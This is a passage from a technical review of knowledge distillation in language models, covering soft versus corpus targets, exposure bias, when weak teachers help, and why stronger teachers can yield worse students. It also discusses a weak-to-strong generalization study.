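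Xie and colleagues prove that distillation is faster only under certain conditions. One is that the matrix is large enough for the discarded directions to matter. Both methods still reach the same set of best solutions. In this model, a teacher can speed up training by removing details the student couldn't represent anyway, even when there is no sampling noise. The model is too simple to show how much this matters in a language model.

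### Thirteen levels of entropy

Xie and colleagues found that distillation reduced the number of training steps GPT-2 students needed at every level of entropy, with the largest reduction on high-entropy text. They trained a GPT-2 medium model on 7.1 billion tokens from C4 and sorted the remaining passages into 13 subsets by the average entropy of its predictions. For each subset, they trained a GPT-2 medium teacher on 6.1 billion tokens. They then trained two GPT-2 small students on 2.48 billion tokens each, one with the corpus tokens as targets and the other with only soft targets.

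Both students used the learning rate that worked best for ordinary training, so the choice of learning rate did not favor distillation. But the teacher had about two and a half times as much training text as the student, which could account for some of the gain.

The gain on the lowest-entropy subset is consistent with Goyal and colleagues' findings. Xie and colleagues sorted whole passages, and even a very predictable passage contains some open-ended positions. They also measured average loss, which can improve while a specific skill such as copying gets worse.

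Other researchers have selected individual positions by the student's entropy instead of the teacher's. *Rethinking Selective Knowledge Distillation* (2026) reports higher average accuracy when the student received soft targets only at the 20% of positions where it was most uncertain. *TIP* (2026) tested a similar rule in on-policy distillation, in which the student writes text and the teacher supplies targets for it. Training on the half of positions with the highest student entropy matched or beat training on all positions on most benchmarks. For a Llama student, accuracy on MATH rose from 71.0% to 74.0%.

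Keeping much less than half of the positions often made the student worse than full distillation. *TIP* attributes this to positions where the student is confident but disagrees with its teacher, which a rule based only on the student's entropy misses. Neither result shows where a soft target is better than a one-hot target, because an uncertain student may have more to learn from either kind.

### Steps that must be exact

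Goyal and colleagues use corpus tokens to correct the teacher at predictable positions. In *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma*, Wang and colleagues found that even tokens sampled from the teacher can help, although they contain no information beyond the teacher's distribution. Their students trained on text generated by the teacher. At each position, the soft target was the teacher's full distribution and the one-hot target was the token the teacher had sampled.

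The table gives average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks. The last column shows results for the paper's best method, which combines the two targets and adds another term to the loss on sampled tokens.

| Teacher and student | Sampled tokens | Soft targets | Fixed mixture | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8B to 1B | 16.4% | 23.3% | 24.2% | 26.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B to 3B | 52.5% | 51.9% | 53.6% | 55.2% |

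The mixture did better than either target alone, even though it made the student match the teacher less closely on the training text. To explain this, Wang and colleagues divide the student's error into two parts:

error on the student's own text = error on the teacher's text + exposure bias.

Here "error" means the KL divergence between teacher and student, and exposure bias is the extra error when the student continues its own text instead of the teacher's. A student with a 1% chance of a mistake at each step gets all 100 steps of a calculation right only 37% of the time. Wang and colleagues found that adding sampled tokens reduced exposure bias by more than it increased the error on the teacher's text.

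They call steps that must be exact "bridges" and steps that allow a choice "gardens". Replacing a plus sign with a minus sign can ruin a derivation, but replacing "excellent" with "great" in a conversation usually changes little. They measure this risk with κ(a | s), the increase in the student's later error if token a appears in context s and the text then continues as the teacher would have written it. A context is a bridge if the sum of κ over the vocabulary is above a chosen threshold.

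They then prove that, under certain conditions, exposure bias is at most the average over the teacher's contexts of

Σ_a κ(a | s) |Δ(a | s)| + C (Σ_a |Δ(a | s)|)²,

where Δ is the student's probability minus the teacher's and C is a constant. The first term is large when the student gives the wrong probability to risky tokens. In a garden, κ is small for every token, so the student does best by matching the teacher's distribution as a whole. In a bridge, it needs to keep its probability on the few safe tokens. Wang and colleagues argue that sampled tokens help more with bridges and soft targets with gardens, so a mixture can give a lower bound than either, though this doesn't guarantee less exposure bias.

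### Testing the explanation

Computing κ exactly is impractical for a real language model, so Wang and colleagues built artificial dialogue, mathematics and code with a vocabulary of 64 tokens. A scripted teacher gave the main token a probability of 0.94 to 0.98 at risky steps and chose among eight equivalent tokens at flexible ones. The table gives the exposure bias of small transformers trained on 4,000 examples.

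| Type of text | Sampled tokens | Soft targets | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | 0.064 | 0.175 | 0.047 |
| Mathematics | 0.032 | 0.148 | 0.026 |
| Code | 0.028 | 0.082 | 0.028 |

In all three cases, sampled tokens gave lower risk in the bridges and soft targets gave lower risk in the gardens. The mixture clearly had the lowest exposure bias for dialogue, but for code its exposure bias was almost the same as with sampled tokens alone. The table leaves out the other part of the student's error, which soft targets are better at reducing.

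For real models, Wang and colleagues use the teacher's confidence to estimate which steps are bridges. One method sets the weight on the soft target to 1 minus the teacher's highest probability, and another makes it proportional to the teacher's entropy. On Qwen2.5, these methods raised average accuracy from 51.9% with pure soft targets to 53.8% and 54.3%, respectively. Reversing the rules lowered it to 51.8% and 51.1%, so it matters where the student gets each kind of target.

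In the artificial data, the teacher's confidence was closely related to risk because the script made the teacher confident at the risky steps. A real teacher, however, may be unsure about a decision that determines everything after it, such as which equation to use. A rule based on confidence would treat that risky decision as open-ended.

Applying entropy regularization equally at every position is simpler and also produced much of the gain. With it, Qwen2.5 reached 54.5%, compared with 55.2% for the paper's best method, and the two methods tied at 55.0% on one of the two coding comparisons. Choosing targets position by position therefore seems to help, but by less than the comparison with pure soft targets suggests.

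The clearest support for exposure bias comes from on-policy distillation. A student that trains on its own text already learns to recover from its mistakes, so adding sampled tokens should help it less. For Llama, the combined method raised average accuracy by 3.0 points when the teacher wrote the training text, but by 0.4 when the student wrote some of it. For Qwen2.5-Coder, the gains were 1.9 and 0.3 points. For Llama and both coding models, on-policy training with soft targets alone also beat the combined method trained on teacher-written text, although each of its training steps took about ten times as long.

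It is still not obvious why sampled tokens should make a student more exact, since on average they give the same gradient as the soft target, with added noise. But this equivalence can fail with finite data. Wang and colleagues trained their reasoning students for two passes over about 66,000 examples. If a context occurs only once in the data, both passes push the student toward the same sampled token. If the teacher's text was sampled at a temperature below 1, it would also over-represent the teacher's most likely tokens.

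Either way, the benefit may not carry over to pretraining, where students see far more text and often see it only once. Corpus tokens have a more lasting advantage there because they can correct the teacher's errors. When a teacher fails to copy a name, a token sampled from it is likely to be wrong too, but the corpus token is right.

The order of training may matter too. Wang and colleagues had some success with a schedule that starts with sampled tokens and gradually adds soft targets. The method in *EGAD* also concentrates on predictable, low-entropy tokens first, but it uses soft targets for them. At high-entropy positions, it also trains the student to match some of the teacher's internal features.

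### Why distillation can also reduce variety

Cha and Cho (2025), in *Why Knowledge Distillation Works in Generative Models*, seem to contradict Goyal and colleagues. They find that distillation makes a student's output better but less varied. They measure this with two averages:

precision = the average log-probability that the true distribution gives to the student's text,

recall = the average log-probability that the student gives to text from the true distribution.

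Recall is the negative of cross-entropy, so ordinary training maximizes it directly. Precision is high when the student generates only text that is likely under the true distribution, even if its outputs are nearly all the same.

Cha and Cho's simplest example has eight separate clusters of points. A student that could represent only one cluster, trained directly on all eight, put most of its probability in the empty space between them, with a precision of −20.3 and a recall of −2.6. Cha and Cho then trained a teacher with four clusters and drew samples almost entirely from its largest one. A student trained on these samples covered a small region well but not the rest, with a precision of −0.7 and a recall of −42.5.

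They repeated the test with language models. They used a 1.7-billion-parameter model as the true distribution, so they could calculate the probability of any text. They trained a 360-million-parameter teacher on its output and then trained 135-million-parameter students on text sampled from the teacher. The last row is for a student trained directly on the large model's text.

| Source of the student's text | Precision | Recall |
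|---|---|---|
| Teacher, sampling temperature 0.8 | −0.79 | −4.35 |
| Teacher, sampling temperature 0.875 | −2.24 | −4.24 |
| Teacher, sampling temperature 0.95 | −3.73 | −4.09 |
| Teacher, sampling temperature 1 | −4.52 | −4.05 |
| Large model, no teacher | −5.60 | −4.01 |

Most of the loss of recall comes from lowering the sampling temperature, which removes unlikely tokens from the student's training text. At a temperature of 1, recall is only 0.03 lower than with direct training. The trade-off therefore comes mainly from training on a narrowed version of the teacher's output, which Goyal and colleagues did not do.

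Their students trained on real text, so the teacher could not narrow the range of contexts. At each position, the soft target included many continuations, and the corpus token could add one to which the teacher assigned low probability. Cha and Cho's students trained only on contexts that the teacher had generated, with one continuation for each. Goyal and colleagues likewise attribute the disagreement to the difficulty of sampling varied pretraining text from a teacher.

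The two groups also measured different things. A student must cover several good solutions to solve a problem in one of 16 attempts, but it can still ignore much unusual text. A student's recall falls when it neglects any part of the true distribution, even if that part wouldn't help with any task.

Wang and colleagues' results fall between these two cases. Their students' predictions had lower entropy with sampled tokens than with soft targets, and a mixture of the two gave intermediate entropy. Adding sampled tokens may therefore improve a student's first answer but reduce the variety of later ones. They report average accuracy, not success over repeated attempts, so the size of that reduction is unknown.

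## When a weaker teacher helps and when it fails

A teacher that predicts text worse than its student can still improve the student, because the corpus tokens the student learns from are noisy too. If soft targets completely replace those tokens, they help in a given context as long as the teacher's error is smaller than the sampling noise that the replacement removes.

### The break-even point

Suppose a token's true probability is 0.1 and the teacher gives it 0.13. The teacher's squared error is 0.03² = 0.0009. A student that estimates the probability by counting how often the token follows the context has an expected squared error of 0.1 × 0.9/n after n occurrences of the context, which is also 0.0009 at n = 100. The teacher's probability is therefore more accurate on average until the context has occurred 100 times, after which the student's count is more accurate.

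A student can also blend the two. With a weight of α on the teacher and 1 − α on the count, its expected squared error is

α²b² + (1 − α)²v,

provided that the two errors are independent. Setting the derivative with respect to α to zero gives the best weight:

α = v / (v + b²).

| Occurrences of the context | Squared error of the count | Best α | Squared error of the best blend |
|---|---|---|---|
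| 25 | 0.0036 | 0.8 | 0.00072 |
| 100 | 0.0009 | 0.5 | 0.00045 |
| 900 | 0.0001 | 0.1 | 0.00009 |

The best blend of the teacher and the count is always more accurate than either alone. After 900 occurrences, when the teacher's squared error is nine times the count's, the blend still improves on the count, but only by 10%.

Too much weight on the teacher makes the estimate worse, however. The blend beats the count alone only if b² is less than v(2 − α)/α. This teacher stops helping after 100 occurrences at α = 1, after 300 at α = 0.5, and after 900 at α = 0.2.

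The independence assumption fails if the teacher learned from the same occurrences as the student. The teacher's error then shares some noise with the student's data, and blending can't remove that shared noise. A neural network also learns from similar contexts, so counting occurrences in the corpus doesn't give the effective number. The formula is therefore more useful for predicting trends than for choosing α. It implies that the best α rises with the teacher's quality and falls as the student learns from more text.

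### Twenty-four teachers for one student

Lu and Liu tested 24 teachers, from very weak to very strong, by combining four model sizes (0.7 to 8.0 billion parameters) with six amounts of training text (10 to 300 billion tokens). Each teacher taught a new student with 1.7 billion parameters, which trained on 50 billion tokens. They used a temperature of 1 and tried six values of α from 0.2 to 1. For comparison, they trained an ordinary student on the same text in the same order.

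The researchers trained all the models on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. They measured perplexity on held-out pages from this collection (in-domain) and on 11 other collections, including code, court cases and text in several languages (out-of-distribution). They also measured accuracy on 15 multiple-choice benchmarks.

The table shows the student's relative improvement over ordinary training for ten of the teachers, using the best α for each measure. With ordinary training, the student had an in-domain perplexity of 12.2.

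| Teacher's size and training tokens | Teacher's perplexity | In-domain perplexity | Out-of-distribution perplexity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7B, 10 billion | 21.2 | −2.9% | −3.2% | −0.5% |
| 1.7B, 10 billion | 16.8 | −1.4% | −1.1% | −0.4% |
| 0.7B, 30 billion | 16.3 | −1.2% | −0.5% | +1.3% |
| 0.7B, 50 billion | 14.9 | −0.3% | +1.6% | +0.7% |
| 0.7B, 300 billion | 12.5 | +0.9% | +4.4% | +1.5% |
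| 1.7B, 50 billion | 12.1 | +1.0% | +3.5% | +1.5% |
| 1.7B, 300 billion | 10.2 | +3.3% | +7.6% | +4.3% |
| 8.0B, 30 billion | 10.0 | +3.2% | +5.4% | +4.3% |
| 8.0B, 100 billion | 8.1 | +4.2% | +8.9% | +3.2% |
| 8.0B, 300 billion | 6.8 | +4.0% | +7.2% | +2.8% |

Only the two weakest teachers, with 0.7 and 1.7 billion parameters and each trained on 10 billion tokens, made the student worse on all three measures. A teacher the same size as the student and trained on the same amount of text improved all three. A teacher with 0.7 billion parameters, trained on 30 billion tokens, was smaller than the student and had seen less text, but it raised the student's accuracy by 1.3%.

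Some of these teachers are weak only on average. The smallest was trained on 300 billion tokens, six times as many as the student. It was slightly worse than the ordinary student on educational web pages but better on multilingual questions, where its perplexity was 8.4 and the student's was 12.1. Training with this teacher improved the student's perplexity on those questions by 16%.

The same small model trained on 50 billion tokens is a better test, because it was worse than the ordinary student on all 12 collections. Its student still improved on nine of the 11 out-of-distribution collections. The largest gain, 6.8%, was on a collection of code. A weak teacher should help most where the student has little evidence of its own, and code is probably rare in educational web pages. But two ordinary models that differed only in their random seeds were 5.5% apart on this collection, so the exact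 size of the gain is uncertain.

### Larger students and more text

A student that learns more from its text should benefit less from a weak teacher. Lu and Liu tested this by training teachers and students of all four sizes on 50 billion tokens each. The three smaller teachers worsened the in-domain perplexity of the student with 8.0 billion parameters by 3.2%, 1.9% and 0.6%, in order of increasing teacher size. A teacher of the student's own size improved it by 0.8%. All four teachers improved the student's out-of-distribution perplexity, by between 1.4% and 7.1%.

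They also trained the 1.7-billion-parameter student, its teachers and the ordinary student on 300 billion tokens each, with α fixed at 0.2. With a teacher of the same size and the same α, the in-domain gain fell from 1.0% at 50 billion tokens to 0.2% at 300 billion, while the out-of-distribution gain fell only from 3.0% to 2.8%. Additional educational web pages reduce the noise in what the student knows about such pages, but it may learn little from them about code or other languages.

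A smaller test with a different model design, Qwen3, gave weaker evidence that weak teachers help. A student with 0.5 billion parameters learned from a teacher with 0.4 billion, and both trained on 10 billion tokens. In-domain perplexity got 2.5% worse, while the other two measures improved by only 0.1% to 0.2%. Lu and Liu count this as confirmation, but such small gains are hard to distinguish from chance.

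### Which gains are larger than chance

The accuracy gains from weak teachers are the least reliable part of the study. Two ordinary models with 3.8 billion parameters, each trained on 50 billion tokens, differed only in their random seeds but averaged 42.9% and 42.2% on the benchmarks. This relative difference of 1.7% is larger than the 1.3% gain from the teacher with 0.7 billion parameters and 30 billion training tokens.

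Almost all of that 1.3% comes from three benchmarks on which the models scored close to chance. On CommonsenseQA, for example, where random guessing gives 20%, accuracy rose from 18.9% to 20.6%. On HellaSwag and ARC-Easy, where the ordinary student scored far above chance, accuracy fell by about two percentage points.

Perplexity is more reliable. When the teacher was the same size as the student and had trained on the same amount of text, the student's perplexity improved on all 12 collections. The improvement averaged 3.5% over the 11 out-of-distribution collections. On the same average, the teacher and the ordinary student, which differed only in their random seed, were about 0.2% apart.

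Choosing the best α separately for each measure also makes the gains look larger. When six results differ only by chance, the highest is on average about 1.3 standard deviations above their mean. Lu and Liu repeated the analysis with a single α per teacher, chosen for the best average over all 27 tests. With the 0.7-billion-parameter teacher trained on 300 billion tokens, the in-domain result changed from a gain of 0.9% to a loss of 0.3%. The results for the teacher matched to the student barely changed. This α was still chosen on the same tests that measured the gains, so some of the inflation remains.

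The same caution applies to the results for the strongest teachers. Among teachers trained on 300 billion tokens, the 1.7-billion-parameter teacher raised accuracy by 4.3%, the 3.8-billion one by 3.5%, and the 8.0-billion one by 2.8%. With a single α per teacher, these gains were 3.2%, 2.8% and 2.8%, so most of the difference disappeared. The out-of-distribution gain from the largest teacher still fell from 7.3% to 6.6% when its training continued from 100 to 300 billion tokens. The extra training improved the teacher itself on eight of those 11 collections and made it worse on the other three, two of which contain code.

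### Choosing the weight on the teacher

The best α rose with teacher quality, as the formula predicts. The α that gave the best in-domain perplexity was 0.2 for every teacher with 0.7 billion parameters and 0.8 for teachers with 8.0 billion parameters trained on at least 50 billion tokens.

Putting too much weight on a weak teacher did far more damage than putting too little on a strong one could. At α = 0.2, the weakest teacher made in-domain perplexity 2.9% worse than ordinary training did, and at α = 1 it made it 69% worse. With the teacher matched to the student, a 1.0% gain became a 5.9% loss. With the strongest teacher, pure distillation improved perplexity by 3.9%, almost as much as the 4.0% from the best mixture.

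The losses at α = 0.2, the lowest weight tested, show only that this weight was too high for the weakest teachers. A lower weight might have helped, because a small enough weight on a teacher always helps a little if the teacher's errors are independent of the sampling noise.

Busbridge and colleagues found that pure distillation did about as well as the best mixture, which fits Lu and Liu's results for strong teachers but not for weak ones. Busbridge and colleagues also observed students that reached a lower cross-entropy than their teachers without ever training on corpus tokens as targets.

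Lu and Liu's figures also imply that a student can outperform its teacher and still do much worse than it would have without one. With pure distillation from the weakest teacher, the student's perplexity was about 20.5, slightly better than the teacher's 21.2, but ordinary training on the same text gave 12.2.

To explain why weak teachers need a low α, Lu and Liu checked whether the true next token was among the teacher's ten most likely tokens and whether it was among the ordinary student's, using about 500,000 tokens per model.

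| True next token in the top ten of | Share of tokens | Change in the distilled student's perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Both models | about 68% | almost none |
| The teacher only | 2–5% | 30–40% better |
| The ordinary student only | 2–4% | 55–65% worse |
| Neither | about 23% | about 10% better |

On this account, a low α limits the harm on tokens where the teacher is wrong and the student would have been right. The student has less to gain from a weak teacher, because there are fewer tokens that only the teacher predicts well. The share of such tokens was 2.3% for a teacher with 0.5 billion parameters and 4.9% for one with 8.0 billion.

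The way the tokens were sorted exaggerates both effects. Some tokens are in the third group because the ordinary student happened to predict them unusually well. A second ordinary student, also trained without a teacher, would probably do worse on those tokens and better on the ones the first student missed.

Sorting tokens by the ordinary student's entropy avoids much of this problem. At each teacher's best α, perplexity improved by at most about 1% on the lowest-entropy tokens and by 4% to 12% on the highest-entropy tokens. Even the 0.5-billion-parameter teacher produced this pattern at α = 0.2, with smaller gains. At α = 0.8 and above, perplexity instead worsened most on the high-entropy tokens. One-hot targets are noisiest at these positions, but a weak teacher is also likely to make its largest errors there, so the choice of α matters most there.

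### Using a small teacher early in training

A weak teacher should be most useful at the start of training, when the student has seen little data. In Lu and Liu's experiments, a higher α made the loss fall faster at first with every teacher. With weak teachers, however, students with a high α later fell behind those with a lower α.

In *A Little Help Goes a Long Way* (2024), Rawat, Sadhanala and colleagues at Google turned this into a training method. Their student had 2.8 billion parameters and their teacher 1.5 billion. Both trained on the Pile, a large mixed collection of text, for 208,000 steps, or about 545 billion tokens. The student trained with a mixed loss (α = 0.667) for the first 36,000 steps and on corpus tokens alone after that.

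They reasoned that a small model predicts the easy parts of a corpus well and neural networks tend to learn easy patterns first. Early in training, the student would therefore mostly learn the patterns the teacher predicts well. Stopping distillation after that would keep the student from copying the teacher's errors on harder text.

In another version, they also selected the text for the first stage. An early checkpoint of the teacher, trained on only a small part of the corpus, scored each passage by the median loss across its tokens. A token's loss was set to zero if the correct token was not among the ten that this model ranked most likely. High-scoring passages were therefore difficult for the small model, but not too difficult.

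| Training | Average score on 28 benchmarks | Cross-entropy on held-out text |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 42.6 | 1.951 |
| Student, corpus tokens only | 47.3 | 1.868 |
| Student, mixed loss throughout | 44.4 | 2.071 |
| Student, mixed loss for the first 36,000 steps | 47.9 | 1.863 |
| Same, with selected text | 48.3 | 1.857 |

Using the teacher throughout training was clearly harmful, but using it only early on gave a small gain. About 70% of that gain in average score came from one benchmark, LAMBADA, which asks for a missing word in a passage. The LAMBADA score rose from 36.2 to 48.3, while the other 27 benchmarks improved by an average of only 0.2 points. Fine-tuning on specific tasks gave stronger evidence that the early teacher had helped. On school mathematics, for example, the student trained with the early teacher reached 34.9% accuracy after fine-tuning, compared with 31.8% for the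 ordinary student.

The results on easy and hard questions fit the explanation. Rawat and colleagues divided the TriviaQA questions into three equal groups by how well the teacher had answered them. After 36,000 steps, the distilled student answered 67% of the easiest group correctly, compared with 63% for the ordinary student, but only 6% of the hardest group, compared with 8%. By the end of training, the student that had used the teacher only early in training had caught up with the ordinary student on the hardest group, with 23% correct compared with 22%. The student that had used the teacher throughout reached only 11%.

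The timing of the switch made little difference. Switching after 20,000, 36,000 or 60,000 steps gave average scores of 47.4, 47.9 and 48.0. The weight formula suggests that α should decline gradually as evidence accumulates. Two gradual schedules did slightly worse than an abrupt stop, but both reduced the teacher's influence over only 4,000 steps, so they did not test a slow decline.

Using the teacher throughout training may have failed more because of the temperature than because the teacher was weak. Rawat and colleagues give the teacher's "temperature" as 0.25, but their formula uses it as an exponent, so it corresponds to τ = 4 and flattens the distribution. After "I work at", true probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 would become about 0.29, 0.27, 0.24 and 0.20. They also softened only the teacher's probabilities, so the student had to learn the flattened distribution.

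This would explain why that student's cross-entropy was worse than its own teacher's, even though a third of its loss came from corpus tokens. It would also explain the mixed result after 36,000 steps, when the distilled student's top guess was right more often than the ordinary student's (57.2% vs. 56.7%) but its cross-entropy was worse. Ordinary training after the switch could correct the flattened probabilities. The experiment doesn't show how well this teacher would have worked with τ = 1 and a lower α throughout.

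The method can save compute if the teacher already exists. The student that had a teacher early in training passed the ordinary student's final average score after 146,000 steps. After accounting for the compute used to run the teacher, Rawat and colleagues put the saving at about 28%, or roughly 58,000 ordinary steps. They estimate that the teacher takes about half as much compute to run as the student, so training it from scratch would take the equivalent of about 104,000 ordinary steps, far more than the method saves. They suggest using a teacher from an earlier generation of models or one trained while testing design choices.

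A better small teacher helped more. With about two and a half times as much training, the teacher's score rose from 42.6 to 43.9, and its student's score rose from 47.9 to 48.7.

### When the student already has the knowledge

The students of weak teachers discussed so far started from random weights and had corpus tokens to correct the teacher's errors. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI instead studied pretrained students that learned a task only from a weaker model's labels. They chose this setup as an analogy for a future in which people must supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

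They first fine-tuned a small model on correct labels and used it to label new examples. They then fine-tuned a large model on those labels. For comparison, they fine-tuned another copy of the large model on correct labels, and measured success by the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

(student − weak teacher) / (strong model with correct labels − weak teacher).

If the weak teacher scores 60%, the student 75%, and the strong model trained on correct labels 90%, the student has recovered half of the gap between 60% and 90%.

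The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest used about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest. On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when its teacher was about as capable as GPT-2. On chess puzzles, students of the weakest teachers recovered almost nothing. When predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap.

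Burns and colleagues attribute the gains to what the strong model has already learned. A model trained on a lot of text about films may already represent whether a review is positive, so the labels only have to indicate which question to answer. Wrong labels that don't fit any pattern the model already represents are then harder to learn than the task itself. As evidence, on many tasks the largest models did about as well with five worked examples in the prompt as they did after fine-tuning on correct labels.

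This explanation can't account for gains early in pretraining, when the student has almost no knowledge to draw out. The experiments also don't compare soft and one-hot targets. The weak models supplied soft labels for the language tasks but only their top move for the chess puzzles.

In both settings, however, the main danger is that the student learns its teacher's errors. With unlimited training data, a student trained only on weak labels should imitate its teacher perfectly and recover none of the gap. Burns and colleagues found that when the student was much stronger than its teacher, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell as it learned those errors, even within a single pass over the data. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap, but finding that moment required the correct labels.

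An added loss term gave the student less reason to copy its teacher by rewarding confidence in its own predictions, even where they contradicted the weak labels. On the language tasks, this raised the typical share recovered from about 25% to nearly 80% when the weakest teacher was paired with the strongest student. It helped less, or even did harm, when the two models were closer in ability.

Burns and colleagues warn that their setup may make the problem look easier than it will be. The students' pretraining text contained many examples of people doing these tasks well, but there may be no such examples for abilities beyond human level. Future models may also imitate human errors more easily than these students imitated the errors of small models.

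### Why a student may not copy its teacher's errors

*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives conditions under which a strong student outperforms its weak teacher. For classification, its bounds imply that the weak model must generalize well and give well-calibrated probabilities, and that the strong model should not train on the weak labels for too long. For regression, it proves that under certain assumptions the student improves on the teacher by at least as much as the two disagree.

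The regression result is easiest to picture with squared error. Suppose the true function is one the student can represent, and any average of two functions the student can represent is also one it can represent. If training finds the closest such function to the teacher, geometry guarantees that

(student's error) ≤ (teacher's error) − (disagreement between student and teacher),

where all three are squared distances. If the teacher's error is 0.09 and the disagreement is 0.03, the student's error is at most 0.06. The student loses the part of the teacher's error that it can't reproduce.

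This would explain how a student can outperform its teacher without any correct labels. It also fits Burns and colleagues' finding that larger students copied fewer of their teachers' errors, even though larger models can represent more functions. When fine-tuning is limited, the functions a pretrained model can easily learn matter more than the full range it could represent.

Neither assumption holds exactly for a language model. If the student can copy the teacher perfectly, the disagreement between them falls to zero, and so does the guaranteed improvement. Longer training on weak labels brings the student closer to a perfect copy, and only other evidence, such as corpus tokens, can then correct the errors it has copied.

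## Why a stronger teacher can produce a worse student

In distillation, improving the teacher helps the student only up to a point, after which the student stops improving and can even get worse. Researchers call this the capacity gap. It is hard to explain if the main danger is that a student copies its teacher's errors, since a teacher with fewer errors should then always be better.

Menon and colleagues found that more accurate image classifiers can give worse probability estimates, but this can't explain why a stronger language-model teacher can produce a worse student when teachers are ranked by cross-entropy.

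### Early evidence from image networks

Cho and Hariharan (2019), in *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation*, trained a small image network, ResNet18, on ImageNet with teachers of increasing size. In a second set of runs, they stopped using soft targets partway through and finished with ordinary labels.

| Teacher | Teacher's error | Student's error | Student's error when distillation stopped early |
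|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30.24% | – |
| ResNet18 | 30.24% | 30.57% | 29.01% |
| ResNet34 | 26.70% | 30.79% | 29.16% |
| ResNet50 | 23.85% | 30.95% | 29.35% |

When training used soft targets throughout, every teacher made the student worse than ordinary training did. When the soft targets were stopped early, all three teachers helped, but the smallest still helped most. The differences between teachers are small enough that chance could explain some of them. On CIFAR-10, where the researchers repeated each experiment five times, larger teachers also produced better students up to a point, then worse ones.

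Cho and Hariharan concluded that small students can't mimic large teachers. One CIFAR-10 student disagreed with its teacher on 4.05% of test images when the teacher was three times as wide as the student, and on 4.81% when the teacher was eight times as wide. Raising the temperature did not help, so overconfident teachers were probably not the cause.

Their results for a shallower student complicate this conclusion. This student could match both teachers equally well on training images, where its disagreement with each was 1.7%. On test images, its disagreement rose from 6.3% with the smaller teacher to 7.0% with the larger one.

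They also found that stopping the teacher's own training early made it a better teacher. Qin and colleagues later saw the same effect in students trained on very little data.

### Teacher assistants

Seyed Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues proposed dividing a large gap between teacher and student into smaller steps. In their method, as *LLaVA-CKD* (2026) describes it, a large teacher trains a mid-sized "teacher assistant" model, which then trains the student.

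Cho and Hariharan tested a similar sequence, distilling from a large network to a medium one and then to a small one, and got almost the same result as distilling directly from the large one. The medium network, when trained in the ordinary way, was already the best teacher for that student, so the large network added nothing.

Later methods change the teacher during the student's training, because a teacher that suits the student at first may not suit it later. According to *Curriculum Learning-Guided Progressive Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026), the intermediate teachers can be early checkpoints of the final teacher, pruned copies of it, or separate models of increasing size. *LLaVA-CKD* uses two existing models that process both images and text as teachers, starting with the smaller one, so it doesn't need to train an assistant model.

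The company Mistral uses intermediate models differently. *Ministral 3* (Liu, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) describes pruning a 24-billion-parameter model to 14 billion parameters, then to 8 billion and 3 billion, with distillation after each step. The original model supplies the soft targets every time, so the intermediate models pass on their weights to the next student but don't act as its teachers.

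### A formula for the student's loss

Busbridge and colleagues built the capacity gap into the formula they fitted to their distillation experiments. It starts from the cross-entropy that the student would reach with ordinary training:

L₀ = 1.220 + (3,355 / N^0.408 + 18,186 / D^0.431)^0.452,

where N is the student's number of parameters, not counting those that convert tokens to vectors, and D is the number of tokens it trains on. The constant 1.220 is their estimate of the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text. If L_T is the teacher's loss, the distilled student's loss is

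L_S = L_T + L_T^(−2.549) × [1 + (L_T / (1.315 L₀))^(1/0.090)]^(−47.0) × (2,243 / N^0.321 + 24,181 / D^0.637)^0.764.

Everything after the first L_T is the gap between student and teacher, and it has three factors:

- L_T^(−2.549) grows as the teacher improves, because a better teacher is harder to match.
- The square bracket, with its negative power, acts as a switch. It is close to 1 when the teacher is much better than the student would be without it, and close to zero when the teacher is worse.
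- The last factor shrinks as the student gets larger or trains on more text.

For a student with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, L₀ is 1.220 + (0.714 + 0.661)^0.452 ≈ 2.375. The last factor of the gap is (2.896 + 0.007)^0.764 ≈ 2.257. With a teacher loss of 2.2, the first two factors are 0.134 and 0.387, so the gap is 0.134 × 0.387 × 2.257 ≈ 0.117. The table shows the same calculation for five teachers.

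| Teacher's loss | Gap | Student's loss | Student's perplexity compared with ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.005 | 2.505 | 14% higher |
| 2.2 | 0.117 | 2.317 | 6% lower |
| 1.9 | 0.364 | 2.264 | 10% lower |
| 1.7 | 0.553 | 2.253 | 11% lower |
| 1.5 | 0.792 | 2.292 | 8% lower |

The weakest teacher harms the student because the student matches it almost perfectly and has no corpus tokens to correct the teacher's errors. Better teachers help, but with diminishing gains. Between the last two rows, the teacher's loss falls by 0.20 but the gap between student and teacher grows by 0.24, so the student gets worse.

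The curve is very flat near its lowest point, so any teacher with a loss between 1.6 and 1.9 gives a student whose perplexity is within about 1% of the best. For this student, a teacher that is somewhat too strong would therefore raise perplexity far less than relying entirely on one that is too weak.

The last two rows are also extrapolations. By the same formula for ordinary training, a 12.6-billion-parameter model trained on 512 billion tokens, the largest size and longest run in the study, would have a loss of about 1.89. But for a student with 198 million parameters trained on 128 billion tokens, the best teacher has a loss of about 2.2, well within the range the researchers could test. A teacher with a loss of 2.0 raises this student's predicted loss from 2.45 to 2.47. That difference is smaller than the formula's typical error of about 1%, so the stronger evidence is that Busbridge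 and colleagues observed the reversal directly in their experiments.

The formula also can't describe the students in the study that outperformed their teachers. The gap is always positive, so the predicted student is always worse than its teacher.

### The problem of a perfect teacher

The formula gives an implausible result for a perfect teacher. If 1.220 is the true entropy of the text, a teacher with that loss would give every token its true probability. With that teacher, the formula predicts a student loss of about 2.58, far worse than the 2.375 from ordinary training.

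Soft targets from a perfect teacher give the same average gradient as corpus tokens, with less noise. Unless the noise is useful, a student trained on them should do at least as well as one trained on corpus tokens, however small the student is. A student's limited capacity can explain why it stops benefiting from better teachers, but not why it would do worse than with no teacher.

The reversal therefore can't continue all the way to a perfect teacher. It must depend on the errors that strong teachers still make, or on some difficulty in training that the formula doesn't describe. A badly chosen learning rate is an unlikely cause, because the same rate worked best for every teacher-student pair that Busbridge and colleagues tested.

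### Patterns that only the teacher can learn

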